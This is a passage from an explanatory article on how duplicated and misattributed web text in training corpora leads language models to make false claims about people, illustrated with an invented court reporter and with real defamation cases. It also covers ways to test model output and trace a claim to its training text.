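# Duplicated and misattributed web text and what language models say about people

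## How web text about a person becomes a model's answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set by training the model on trillions of words of text, mostly from the public web. This training corpus includes news reports, biographies, court records and obituaries, so the model picks up information about the people they name. When a user asks about one of those people, the answer comes from information stored in the parameters and, in many products, from pages that a search engine fetches at that moment.

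Some of these answers are false. A plausible false statement from a model is called a hallucination, whatever its cause. Some hallucinations don't come from any particular text. If a fact appears exactly once in the training data (a single-occurrence fact, or monofact), the model may learn it too weakly to reproduce it, and guess instead. Other hallucinations come from text in the training data, either a wrong passage that appeared many times or a correct passage that was separated from the person it described. Misattribution is attaching a fact, act, quotation or role to the wrong person or source. People often do this on the web, and the steps that turn web pages into training text can add more misattributions.

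### An invented case: Anna Keller

Anna Keller is a court reporter whose newspaper has published 300 trial reports under her byline. During a fraud trial, a news agency sends out a photograph of her outside the courthouse with a caption that wrongly names her as the defendant. On 120 websites, editors publish the caption with light changes. The agency then issues a correction, which three sites copy. Another woman named Anna Keller, with no connection to the reporter, has a burglary conviction, which appears on records sites that use the same template for every person they list. (The offences differ on purpose: if a model calls the reporter a fraudster, the caption is the likelier origin, and if it calls her a burglar, the records pages are.)

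A model could go wrong about her in four ways.

| Misattribution | What goes wrong | A false answer about the reporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong person | Someone else did it | She has a burglary conviction |
| Wrong role | She had a part in the event, but a different one | She stood trial for fraud |
| Wrong author or speaker | The words are real, but another person wrote or spoke them | She made a remark that she had in fact quoted from a judge |
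| Wrong source | The claim exists, but it came from elsewhere | Court records name her as the defendant, when only the caption did |

Two of these errors have common forms, called namesake merging and role reversal. Namesake merging combines facts about different people who share a name into one description, as with the burglary. Role reversal presents someone who reported on, judged or suffered an act as the person who committed it. The agency's caption is itself a role reversal, so a model that repeats it is reproducing its training text accurately. A model could also make the same error without the caption, after training on 300 correct reports in which her name appears near words like "accused" and "guilty".

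### Where the copies come from

News agencies sell text for republication, and subscribers run it under their own headlines. This produces some exact duplicates, but mostly near-duplicates, which differ only by small edits. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, so an error in a biography can stay on mirror sites long after Wikipedia's editors have removed it. People-search and arrest-record sites use databases to generate templated text, in which the wording is fixed and only the details change. One public record can appear on several of these sites. A funeral home, a local newspaper and a memorial site may all carry the same obituary, including the names of living relatives. Quotation sites copy from each other and often give a famous name but not the book or speech, so readers have no source to check the attribution against.

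Crawling also creates duplicates. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes repeated snapshots of the web, and a page that stays online for years can appear in many of them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus built from 104 such snapshots. After basic filtering, 38.7 billion documents remained, and 67% of them were exact copies of others. Once those were removed, 23% of the remaining documents were near-copies.

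*K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports a much lower rate of exact duplicates, 17% of 48.8 billion documents. The gap probably reflects differences in method more than differences in the web text. The K2 team ran its exact-match step locally, to reduce the work of a later global search for near-duplicates, and the web portion of the finished corpus contained only 6.4 billion documents. A duplication rate means little unless the reader knows the matching rule and the stage at which the rate was measured.

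The K2 team also found that small groups of near-duplicates were typically versions of one page that someone had kept editing, such as a staff list. Groups of 1,000 or more were usually templated text such as disclaimers. The 120 copies of the Keller caption fall between these sizes.

### From web page to plain text

A model trains on plain text, so software called an extractor pulls the main text out of each page's HTML and leaves out the menus and advertisements. This step can also remove bylines. *Dripper* (2025), which presents a small language model for extraction, describes a pre-processing step that deletes every "header" and "aside" element before the extraction model receives the page. News sites often put the headline and byline in a "header" element and author notes in an "aside" element. The pipeline behind *AICC* (2025), a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words),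 deletes the same elements. One of the extraction prompts in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) explicitly instructs the model to leave out author names, author bios and date stamps.

In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a small model that extracts and then cleans web pages, and their cleaning rules list bylines among the things to keep. But the model learned extraction from Dripper's output, and the cleaning rules can't keep a byline that extraction has already removed.

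Finding an article's author is hard even for software built to do it. In *Author Unknown*, Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues (2024) tested five existing packages and one method of their own on 754 news articles in ten languages. On the English articles, the best package scored 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the extracted name fully overlaps with the real byline.

Extractors can also make the opposite mistake and keep captions that should be removed. Dallabetta, Dobberstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundus* that every newspaper formats its pages differently, which makes it difficult for a general-purpose extractor to tell article text from captions and unrelated asides. They tested several extractors on 80 articles from 16 publishers. The widely used Trafilatura averaged about 90 out of 100 for matching the true article text, but scored only 42 on one publisher's pages. Once a page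 is reduced to lines of plain text, nothing links a caption to its photograph, so the caption of a "related story" picture can appear directly under a paragraph about somebody else's arrest.

Records pages depend on tables, and Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that three common extractors damage them differently. One generally drops tables, one sometimes runs columns together, and one can lose the contents of cells. If a court list has one column for defendants and another for their lawyers, running the columns together leaves two names and a charge, without showing which person was charged. Conversations lose information too. For one set of chat logs, the K2 team replaced usernames with generic placeholders, which protects privacy but also removes the speaker's identity.

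On the web, 300 pages present Keller as a reporter and 120 present her as a defendant. If extraction removes the byline from most of her reports, those trial stories enter the corpus without her name, while the caption keeps it because it is part of the sentence. The corpus could then contain more pages that present her as a defendant than as a reporter. Checking for this requires looking at the extracted text, since the live pages still show her byline.

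### Filters, rewriting and duplicate removal

The next step is filtering for spam, language, length and quality, which removed 84.6% of all documents in *Olmo 3*. As a crude illustration, if each page about Keller independently had the same 15.4% chance of surviving, the chance of losing all three corrections would be 0.846³, or about 61%. About 18 of the 120 false captions would remain on average, and the chance of losing all of them would be negligible. Real news pages surely survive more often than the average web page, but at any given survival rate below 100%, losing all three corrections is more likely than losing all 120 captions.

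Which pages survive also depends partly on the choice of tools. Li and colleagues ran the same crawl through three text extractors and then identical filters, and only 39% of the surviving pages survived with more than one extractor. Yu and colleagues used a separate language model to grade the pages that common filtering rules discard. Depending on the rule, it rated 31% to 65% of them worth keeping.

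Cleaning can also remove details that distinguish two people with the same name. The ReScraper rules delete phone numbers, email addresses and physical addresses as noise. This is reasonable for privacy, but a street address may be the only sign that the Anna Keller on a people-search page is not the reporter.

ReScraper also rewrites some pages that are informative but badly cluttered, and its instructions mention biographies as a typical case. To create training examples for this step, Yu and colleagues told another model to paraphrase pages while preserving the facts. They discarded paraphrases that were empty, contained stray artifacts or had an implausible length. They applied no other test, so they did not check whether each name was still matched to the right action.

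The next step is deduplication, which removes repeated text and usually leaves one document from each group of near-duplicates. Pipelines differ in which document they keep. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the most recently crawled copy. The K2 team preferred curated sources to general web pages, then newer documents to older ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ranking by source priority and document quality. None of these rules tests for accuracy. If the three sites corrected the caption in place, their pages differ from the other 120 by a few words and may well fall into the same group. The crawl date could then determine whether the corpus presents Keller as a reporter or as a defendant.

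Deduplication may not remove any copies of the caption, though. It mostly compares whole documents, so 120 copies can remain if each site put the caption in its own article. Olmo 3's pipeline also checks for repeated passages inside documents, but only for strings of at least 500 bytes, and a one-sentence caption is shorter than that.

Some developers also put repetition back on purpose, treating the number of copies as a rough sign of quality. In the K2 corpus, a web document that had 101 to 1,000 copies gets a weight of 8, and one that had two to five copies gets a weight of 3. If copies of the false caption formed one group and copies of a correction notice formed another, a ratio of 40 to 1 on the web would become 8 to 3 in training, which is far less lopsided but still favours the error.

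### What training leaves in the model

During training, a language model learns to predict the next word. The software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that word more probable next time. If the text reads "Anna Keller, the defendant", each copy makes the model slightly more likely to predict "defendant" after her name. This procedure can take a page's reliability into account only indirectly, through provenance, the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and when. Extraction often removes that record before training, unless the developers store it separately for provenance filtering, the practice of keeping, dropping or weighting text by its source.

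Developers also add text that models wrote. For the K2 corpus, a language model generated questions and answers about web documents, and the team appended them to the originals. When another model graded a sample, it rated more than 95% of the pairs as fully supported by the passage. A pair can meet that standard and still be false if the passage is wrong. For a page with the false caption, the question "Who was the defendant?" with the answer "Anna Keller" would pass, and the corpus would then contain the error as the answer to a question a user might ask.

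The form matters because a model can retain text in more than one way. Memorization is the ability to reproduce or recognize specific training text. Factual recall is the ability to state a fact from that text in answer to a differently worded question. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted invented biographies into training data in controlled numbers of copies. With 16 copies, their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, filled in a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt supplied most of the biography, but did much worse when given only the person's name. Accuracy from the name alone was higher when they inserted paraphrases instead of identical copies, at least at high numbers of copies. The lightly edited text on the 120 Keller sites falls between identical copies and paraphrases, and it is unclear how much the edits would help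 factual recall.

Neither ability shows that a model makes a stable claim, which is a statement it repeats across rewordings of the question and repeated sampling (asking the same question again, since answers vary by chance). A model may complete the caption word for word and still describe Keller as a journalist when a user asks what she does. It may also call her a defendant once in twenty tries. Saying that a model "believes" something is shorthand for saying that it makes a stable claim, and implies nothing about a mind.

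After this, developers train the model into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its answers. Little of that material is likely to concern a local court reporter, and it mainly affects how the model presents information about her. Before this stage, the model can produce a range of continuations after her name, some with "reporter" and some with "defendant". The assistant typically gives one of them in a complete, confident sentence, though developers can also train it to answer "I don't know".

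### Retrieval at answer time

Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually through a web search, and adds them to the user's question. A search can find a correction that never made it into the training corpus, but it can also return the copies. Schelpe (2026) notes in *Merlin*, a company paper about removing repeated text from prompts, that retrieved passages routinely overlap. Even if the training corpus has been deduplicated, a search for Keller could return five versions of the same caption, which look like five independent reports, next to a records page for her namesake.

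Retrieval also makes the source of an error hard to identify. The sentence "Anna Keller was the defendant in a fraud trial" reads the same whether the model drew it from its parameters or from a retrieved page. A link beside the sentence does not prove that the claim came from the linked page, since the model may have cited a page that never made it.

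## Testing what a model says about a person and tracing it to training text

A screenshot of a false answer proves that a product gave that answer once, but not how often it does so, whether other questions produce the same answer, or whether the claim came from the model's parameters or a fetched page. Finding out requires a planned test in which the tester changes one condition at a time and saves every result.

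### Asking the questions

The basic questions should be neutral, such as "Who is Anna Keller?" or "What is Anna Keller known for?" A question like "What was Anna Keller convicted of?" assumes a conviction, and the model may supply one. Users ask leading questions, so they are worth testing, but the tester should report those results separately because the parties to a lawsuit may dispute whether the question's wording led to the answer.

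Each question needs several wordings, because small changes can alter the result. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the fragment "Jussi Jääskeläinen's birthplace is mi", and it correctly completed the town as Mikkeli. When they replaced "birthplace" with "birth location", Mikkeli fell far down the model's ranking.

The tester should also ask each wording repeatedly, starting a new conversation each time. Some assistants store notes about their users, so the tester should turn that memory feature off. Randomness should stay at the product's normal setting, because at zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the tester learns little more from a hundred repeats than from one.

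Testers can next vary how much the question reveals about the person. If the burglary appears in answers about "Anna Keller" and disappears for "Anna Keller, the court reporter", the model was probably drawing on text about her namesake. But the words "court reporter" are also associated with trials, which could make an accusation more likely. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off, because context helps to single out one person but can also steer the model toward stereotypes. It therefore makes sense to also try a detail unrelated to courts, such as her home city.

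The tester should run the same questions with web search on and off. Answers with search on show what users get that day, but they can change whenever the pages or the search rankings change, so the tester has to save the fetched pages too. Developers also sell access through an API, a connection that lets software query the model directly. Staufer and Morehouse note that API models have fewer safety filters than consumer chatbots, so a false claim may come up more often through the API than in the app.

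A model may also generate accusations against people it has no information about, so the test needs control names. Staufer and Morehouse invented 100 of them by combining common first names and surnames from different countries. They then discarded any name for which Google suggested a different spelling, to avoid close matches with real people. For Keller, the best controls are invented court reporters. If the model describes them as defendants in 4% of its answers, a 4% rate for Keller is no evidence that it learned anything about her in particular. Real court reporters who haven't been misidentified in a caption are also a useful comparison, because their names appear in trial reports too.

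The log should contain every prompt and full answer, including the harmless answers, which are needed to calculate how often the claim appears. It should also record the model version, the settings, the date and time, and the number of calls. Staufer and Morehouse consulted a data protection lawyer, who asked for most of these items, along with a measure of how reliably the claim recurs and a stable link to the output.

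### How many answers are enough

If 100 independent answers about Keller contain no false claims, the true rate of answers with a false claim could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If that rate is p, the chance of getting 100 answers with no false claims is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. At that rate, 10,000 people asking about her would get about 300 false answers.

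| Answers, none with a false claim | Highest true rate compatible with this at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same figures, except in very small tests. If one of the 100 answers contains a false claim, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the questions resemble those that users ask. Suppose one in ten of users' phrasings always triggers the false claim and the rest never do. A tester who picks ten phrasings at random and asks each of them ten times has a 35% chance of missing the claim (0.9¹⁰), despite collecting 100 answers. With 100 phrasings asked once each, the chance is below 0.003%. Adding phrasings therefore helps more than adding repeats when estimating how often users see a false claim,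 but repeats are still needed to tell a stable claim from an occasional one.

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still change that answer when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as a discussion in which other AI agents agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

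Xu and colleagues also asked the models about related facts. Under simulated pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on questions where it did well on the related facts, and by 28.8 points where it did poorly on them. These were true facts, so it is only an inference that false claims about people behave the same way. Still, a tester can easily add related questions, such as who the defendant in the fraud trial was, who reported on it and where Keller works. If the model calls Keller the defendant in one answer and names the real defendant in another, the accusation is probably not firmly fixed in the model.

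### Scoring a biography claim by claim

Short answers are easy to score, but users often ask for a biography, which may mix twenty true statements with one false one. A common method for scoring biographies is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then compares each statement with a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of statements the source supports.

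The method has a weakness when people share a name. Suppose a model writes that Anna Keller works for a newspaper, has published 300 trial reports and has a burglary conviction. Each statement is true of someone named Anna Keller, but no single person fits all three. If the checker searches all available documents, the text still scores three out of three.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found real cases of a model combining facts about different people with the same name. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, wrote a biography of a Dick Hanley born in 1936 who died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man from American football. Wikipedia supports each statement separately, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

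Their alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps between splitting and checking. The scorer groups the statements that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who best fits the group and checks the statements only against that person's page. The Keller text forms one group, the reporter fits it best, and the score falls to two out of three. If the model had written that there are two women named Anna Keller and described each correctly, the statements would form two groups and the text would keep its full score.

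Chiang and Lee tested models on 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people and things with the same name. Each name had 4.6 entries on average. They gave each model five retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography. The passages kept their titles, some of which contained labels such as "(Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell people apart. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

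| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages but worse at distinguishing between people.

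The paper summarises the drop for open models as over 10%, which is a little stronger than its detailed results. Among the human-scored models, only Llama lost more than ten points. With an automatic scorer on all 500 names, the drop for four open models ranged from about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model and the examples in the prompt. The automatic scorer was also more lenient than people, giving Llama 86.4 on the same biographies that annotators scored at 78.4. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones probably merge namesakes less often, but the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model.

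D-FActScore needs changes before it can test what a model says about a particular person. It links each group of statements to whoever fits best, so an accurate biography of the burglar would get full marks even if the user had asked about the reporter. The tester should therefore specify the intended person in advance. Private people rarely have Wikipedia pages, so someone has to assemble a separate file on each namesake. Accusations should also be counted separately, because a biography with 19 correct statements and one invented conviction would still score 95%.

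Single statements also need enough detail to be checked. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), a statement that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships can look true until the checker specifies that it is about the Swedish footballer of that name. Too much detail causes the opposite error. If the statement also gives her birth date and club, a document that confirms the main point but omits the birth date does not support the whole statement.

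Gunjal and Durrett measured the opposite error, adding too much detail, using evidence articles that a language model wrote to leave out one background detail. A simple instruction to add context turned 13.4% of claims from supported to unsupported, and a stricter instruction turned 3.9%. They inspected those cases and judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively, really contained excess detail. For Keller, "the court reporter Anna Keller has a burglary conviction" probably has about the right amount of detail.

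### What the 2026 name audit measured

Staufer and Morehouse built a tool that lets people test what a model associates with their own names. It covers 50 features, from eye colour to criminal convictions. They first used the method to test eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok-3 and three small open models, on 100 famous people and the 100 invented names.

Commercial APIs generally don't report the probability a model assigns to a sentence the user supplies, so the tool asks the model to correct a sentence whose last word is cut off. For the feature "residence", one probe is "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and the model has to return the corrected last word. The tool uses up to five wordings for each feature. It ends each wording with the first two characters of the true answer, and then with each of 20 random two-character beginnings. With five wordings and one true answer, that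 makes 105 probes. The tool then ranks the completions, mostly by how often each one appears.

Most models converged on single answers much more for famous people than for invented ones, which suggests that the method detects associations with particular names. But convergence didn't guarantee accuracy, as many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 residents of EU countries use the tool with GPT-4o. Each participant chose three features and judged the results. The top guess was right 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 features, including gender (94%), sexual orientation (84%), native language (77%) and eye colour (72%).

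Some of the eleven features were tested on very few people. The answer for "Number of people killed" was right for seven of the eight participants who chose it, but a model that always answers zero would also do well there. The answer for "Awards received" was right for two of three. Accuracy was much lower for the features that would identify someone like Keller. GPT-4o got the occupation right for only 2 of 30 participants, although 25 of the 30 said that the information was online.

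The probes also included the first two characters of the true answer, which are enough to give away a person's gender. The tool tries to correct for this by asking the same thing about an unnamed "Person" and subtracting the result. However, this corrects only the probability part of the ranking, which has a weight of 5%, and not the frequency part, which has a weight of 95%. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o wasn't just giving the most common value, since it also did well for people with blue eyes. But the probe for a participant who typed "blue" included the letters "bl", which weakens that argument.

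A model can also guess correctly from the name alone, inferring gender from a first name and native language from a surname, even if it never trained on any text about the person. Participants who thought their names revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, against 28.4% for those who thought theirs did not. Memorization may also contribute, as accuracy was 60.8% for information that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. But information that people put online may also be easier to guess, so this difference doesn't prove that the model memorized it.

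Staufer and colleagues list four possible origins of a correct answer: a specific record in the training data, an inference from context, a combination of indirect clues, and general population rates. The output looks the same in each case, but specific details can help narrow down the origin. The researchers put the chance of guessing a full date of birth at less than 1 in 35,000, so a correct one suggests that the date was in the training data.

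The same reasoning applies to false claims. The claim "Anna Keller was involved in a fraud case" could come from her job, her namesake or a guess. If the model's answers repeatedly include an odd phrase or a wrong date that appears only in the agency's caption, the caption is much more likely to be the source.

### Searching an open corpus

When developers publish a training corpus, anyone with the right software can search it for the caption. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Anna Keller, the defendant" are next to each other in the list, so the software can find and count them without scanning the corpus.

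Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on this index that starts from a model's answer. For one of the Allen Institute's earlier open models, OLMo 2 32B, it searches the full training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. An average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool works in these steps:

1. It finds the longest word sequences in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
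2. It keeps the sequences that are least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and to contain rare words. An answer of 450 tokens yields 23 of them.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each sequence, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer.

OLMoTrace would show at most ten copies of the caption, so a tester who wants to know how many exist would need to query the index directly. The documents it shows also vary in relevance. A human expert who tested an early version rated the top document's relevance 1.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

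Exact search can miss edited copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes this problem in computer code, where renaming variables breaks a match into short fragments that many files share. After such renaming, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens. Light edits to a news caption could have the same effect, so a search for Keller should include short phrases and likely variants.

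Researchers can also count the documents that contain both the name and the accusation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how such counts relate to which facts models recall. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject and the answer. Other researchers removed or anonymised those mentions before training and found that the models learned fewer of the facts. But models also recall some facts for which researchers find no document that mentions both the subject and the answer.

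For Keller, a raw count would be misleading. Among pages that keep her byline, "Anna Keller" and "fraud" could appear together in her own reports, the 120 false captions and the three corrections, so someone has to read a sample and sort the pages by the role they give her. The raw count is still somewhat useful because Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to learn which words occur together rather than how they relate. Even her correct reports may therefore lead a model to associate her with fraud.

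The last step is to group near-duplicates, for example by measuring how many short word sequences two passages share. The tester should compare the passages around the name, not whole articles. For Keller, the result would be 120 pages with one origin. Both numbers are worth reporting, because the number of copies matters for what a model could learn and the single origin shows that nobody confirmed the claim independently.

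### Why a match does not prove cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. If the false sentence about Keller is in the corpus, the model may have learned it there, but it may also have learned the claim from a paraphrase that the search missed, or produced the sentence by combining her name with the usual language of trial reports. A model can complete some passages word for word after developers have removed every matching copy from its training data.

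Causation depends on a comparison: would the model still have made the claim if the document had not been in its training data? The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the document. Doing this for every document separately is impossible at the scale of a modern corpus, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining. The formula is:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

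Here g(document) is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error on the document. g(answer) is the same list for the answer. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more probable. H, the Hessian, describes how these effects change as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ corrects for that. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have a billion rows and columns, so every practical method uses an approximation.

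*TiKMiX* (2025), a paper on choosing training data, notes that researchers at Anthropic applied such an approximation to models with up to 50 billion parameters. The estimates are still a poor guide to where a model learned a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test in which an influence method found fewer documents stating a fact than keyword search. In another test, the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

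Sindlinger and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They trained one model on text that included a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and another after removing all the text they could identify that stated it. If only the first model learned the fact, they checked whether influence methods picked out the removed text. On average the methods found relevant documents, but these didn't always state the fact. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

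Duplicates make influence estimates harder to interpret. Removing one copy of the Keller caption leaves 119 others, so the estimated influence of each copy could be close to zero even if the copies together caused the false claim. Sindlinger and colleagues list missed group effects like this among the method's known weaknesses. *TiKMiX* extends influence functions to groups of documents, though it is meant for comparing whole domains of training data. Applying it to the Keller caption would mean grouping the copies, then estimating their joint influence.

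Researchers are developing better methods for finding the source of a model's answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles, so the researchers knew where each fact came from. They included decoy articles on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. The best existing search method placed 37% of the true sources in its top ten on average, and their own method placed 52%, still missing nearly half.

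Retraining remains the strongest test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. But retraining takes a lot of computing even on a small scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports using about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its influence estimates this way. In Keller's case, a less demanding experiment would be to train two copies of an open model a little further, one with the captions and one without. If only the copy with the captions called her a defendant, that would show that the captions can cause the claim, but not that they caused it in a particular commercial product.

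### When the corpus is secret

Most people who complain about a false claim can't inspect the model's training data because it is secret, but they can still test the model's output. With search off and proper controls, they can measure how often the model makes the claim and whether it does so more often for this name than for comparable ones. If the claim appears only with search on, the fetched pages are the first place to look for its source.

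They can also look for public text that could explain the claim. Common Crawl's archive is open, so anyone can check whether it captured a page with the false caption before the model came out. A capture shows that the page was available to developers who used the archive, but not that the model was trained on it, since filtering may have removed the page and developers may have other sources. Finding the caption in a published corpus built from the same archive makes its inclusion in the training data more plausible, but is still indirect evidence.

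If a thorough search finds no page that makes the accusation, the accusation is more likely to be a guess or a wrong combination of true facts. This evidence is also weak, because pages disappear from the web and private datasets can't be searched.

Staufer and colleagues write that audits of outputs "establish associations, not provenance". The developer can go further by searching the training corpus and counting the copies. An outsider can make that search easier by logging the exact claim, the recurring details and the addresses of the suspected pages.

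## Identifying why a false claim arises

A false claim about a person can have at least five causes. The model may reverse the person's role in a real event, merge the person with a namesake, repeat a false source, invent details about someone it has little information on, or misread pages fetched by a search. The cause matters because the repairs differ. Removing copies of a false caption does not help if no page contained the accusation, and changing the training corpus may not help if the model makes the error while reading search results. Two causes can also act together, as when a search product misreads its pages by merging two people.

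### Role reversal

In August 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials for years, typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to see how it would use his articles. Copilot's answers described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a con man who preyed on widowed people. They also included his address and telephone number. The descriptions fitted defendants in cases he had reported on, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

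The usual explanation for such a false claim is the model's training. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne argues that the words most strongly associated with Bernklau's name came from the crimes he had covered. Thorne writes that Bernklau's articles were "presumably" in the training corpus, which Microsoft has not published.

This fits the evidence in Sindlinger and colleagues' review that models learn co-occurring words more readily than relations. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 study by Kang and Choi among work showing that models can fall back on common patterns. In their own example, they asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, and it named Kim Jong Un. The country's name influenced the answer more than the word "singer" did. In Bernklau's case, the model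 would have followed the strong association between his name and the crimes and neglected the fact that he only reported them.

But Copilot also used web search, so the training-data explanation is an inference. The model could have fetched one of his articles and mistaken his byline for the name of the accused. In one answer, Copilot described him as a 54-year-old from the Tübingen/Calw district who had confessed in court. Such specific details suggest that the answer drew on a particular court report, which the model could have fetched or memorized.

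Later events don't settle the question. The accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they came back a few days later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 770* also records that the removal worked only temporarily. A change in the search results could explain the return, but so could an unreliable filter. Microsoft then added a prepared response for questions about Bernklau, so asking Copilot again would no longer reveal the original cause.

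An earlier case gives better evidence that a model can reverse roles without search. In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning (2026) describes how ChatGPT generated false claims in early 2023 that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had been sentenced to prison for foreign bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who had reported the bribery to the authorities. ChatGPT normally answered without searching the web at that time, so the error probably came from its parameters. Hood later said that a newer version described his role correctly.

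The clearest sign of role reversal is that each accusation matches a real event in which the person had a different role. For Keller, a tester could take ten trials she covered and ask the model who stood trial in each and who reported on it. If the model names her as the defendant in several of them, the single false caption can't explain all of these errors. If it also names other court reporters as defendants, even though no caption has misidentified them, the cause is more likely to be the association between their names and the language of trials.

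### Namesake merging

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches aviation and promotes himself as "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, is a convicted terrorist who tried to join the Taliban shortly after the September 11 attacks. In a 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft, the professor alleged that its Bing search engine and chatbot had presented them as the same man.

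Browning reproduces the text from the complaint. It opens with the professor's company, military service and degrees, then continues, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each half is true of a different person. The word "However" makes the combined text false by presenting the contrast between two people's lives as a change in one person's life. Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition".

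The text also linked to the other man's Wikipedia page, which suggests that the software merged the two men's details while combining search results. No court has examined how this happened. In *Jeffery Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service. The court did not rule on whether Microsoft had defamed him.

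The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had a similar experience with Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that often appear above search results. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled his concert after reading a summary with false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online. The First Nation later apologised to him. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

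That explanation rests on MacIsaac's own account. He sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026, but Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that he ended the case on July 29, before any court had tested the claims. If MacIsaac is right, a shared surname was enough to cause the merger. A tester looking for Keller's namesakes should therefore include people whose names are spelled similarly or who share only the surname.

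Models can often keep namesakes apart when the surrounding text helps. A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called a vector. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether the vectors for names in real sentences formed a separate cluster for each person, place or organisation. On ambiguous names, five open models scored between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means complete separation.

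Context accounts for much of that success. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the input, before the model had combined the name with the surrounding words, to 0.87 at the eighth layer. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input and clearly separate by the eighth layer. The question "Who is Anna Keller?" gives the model no such context.

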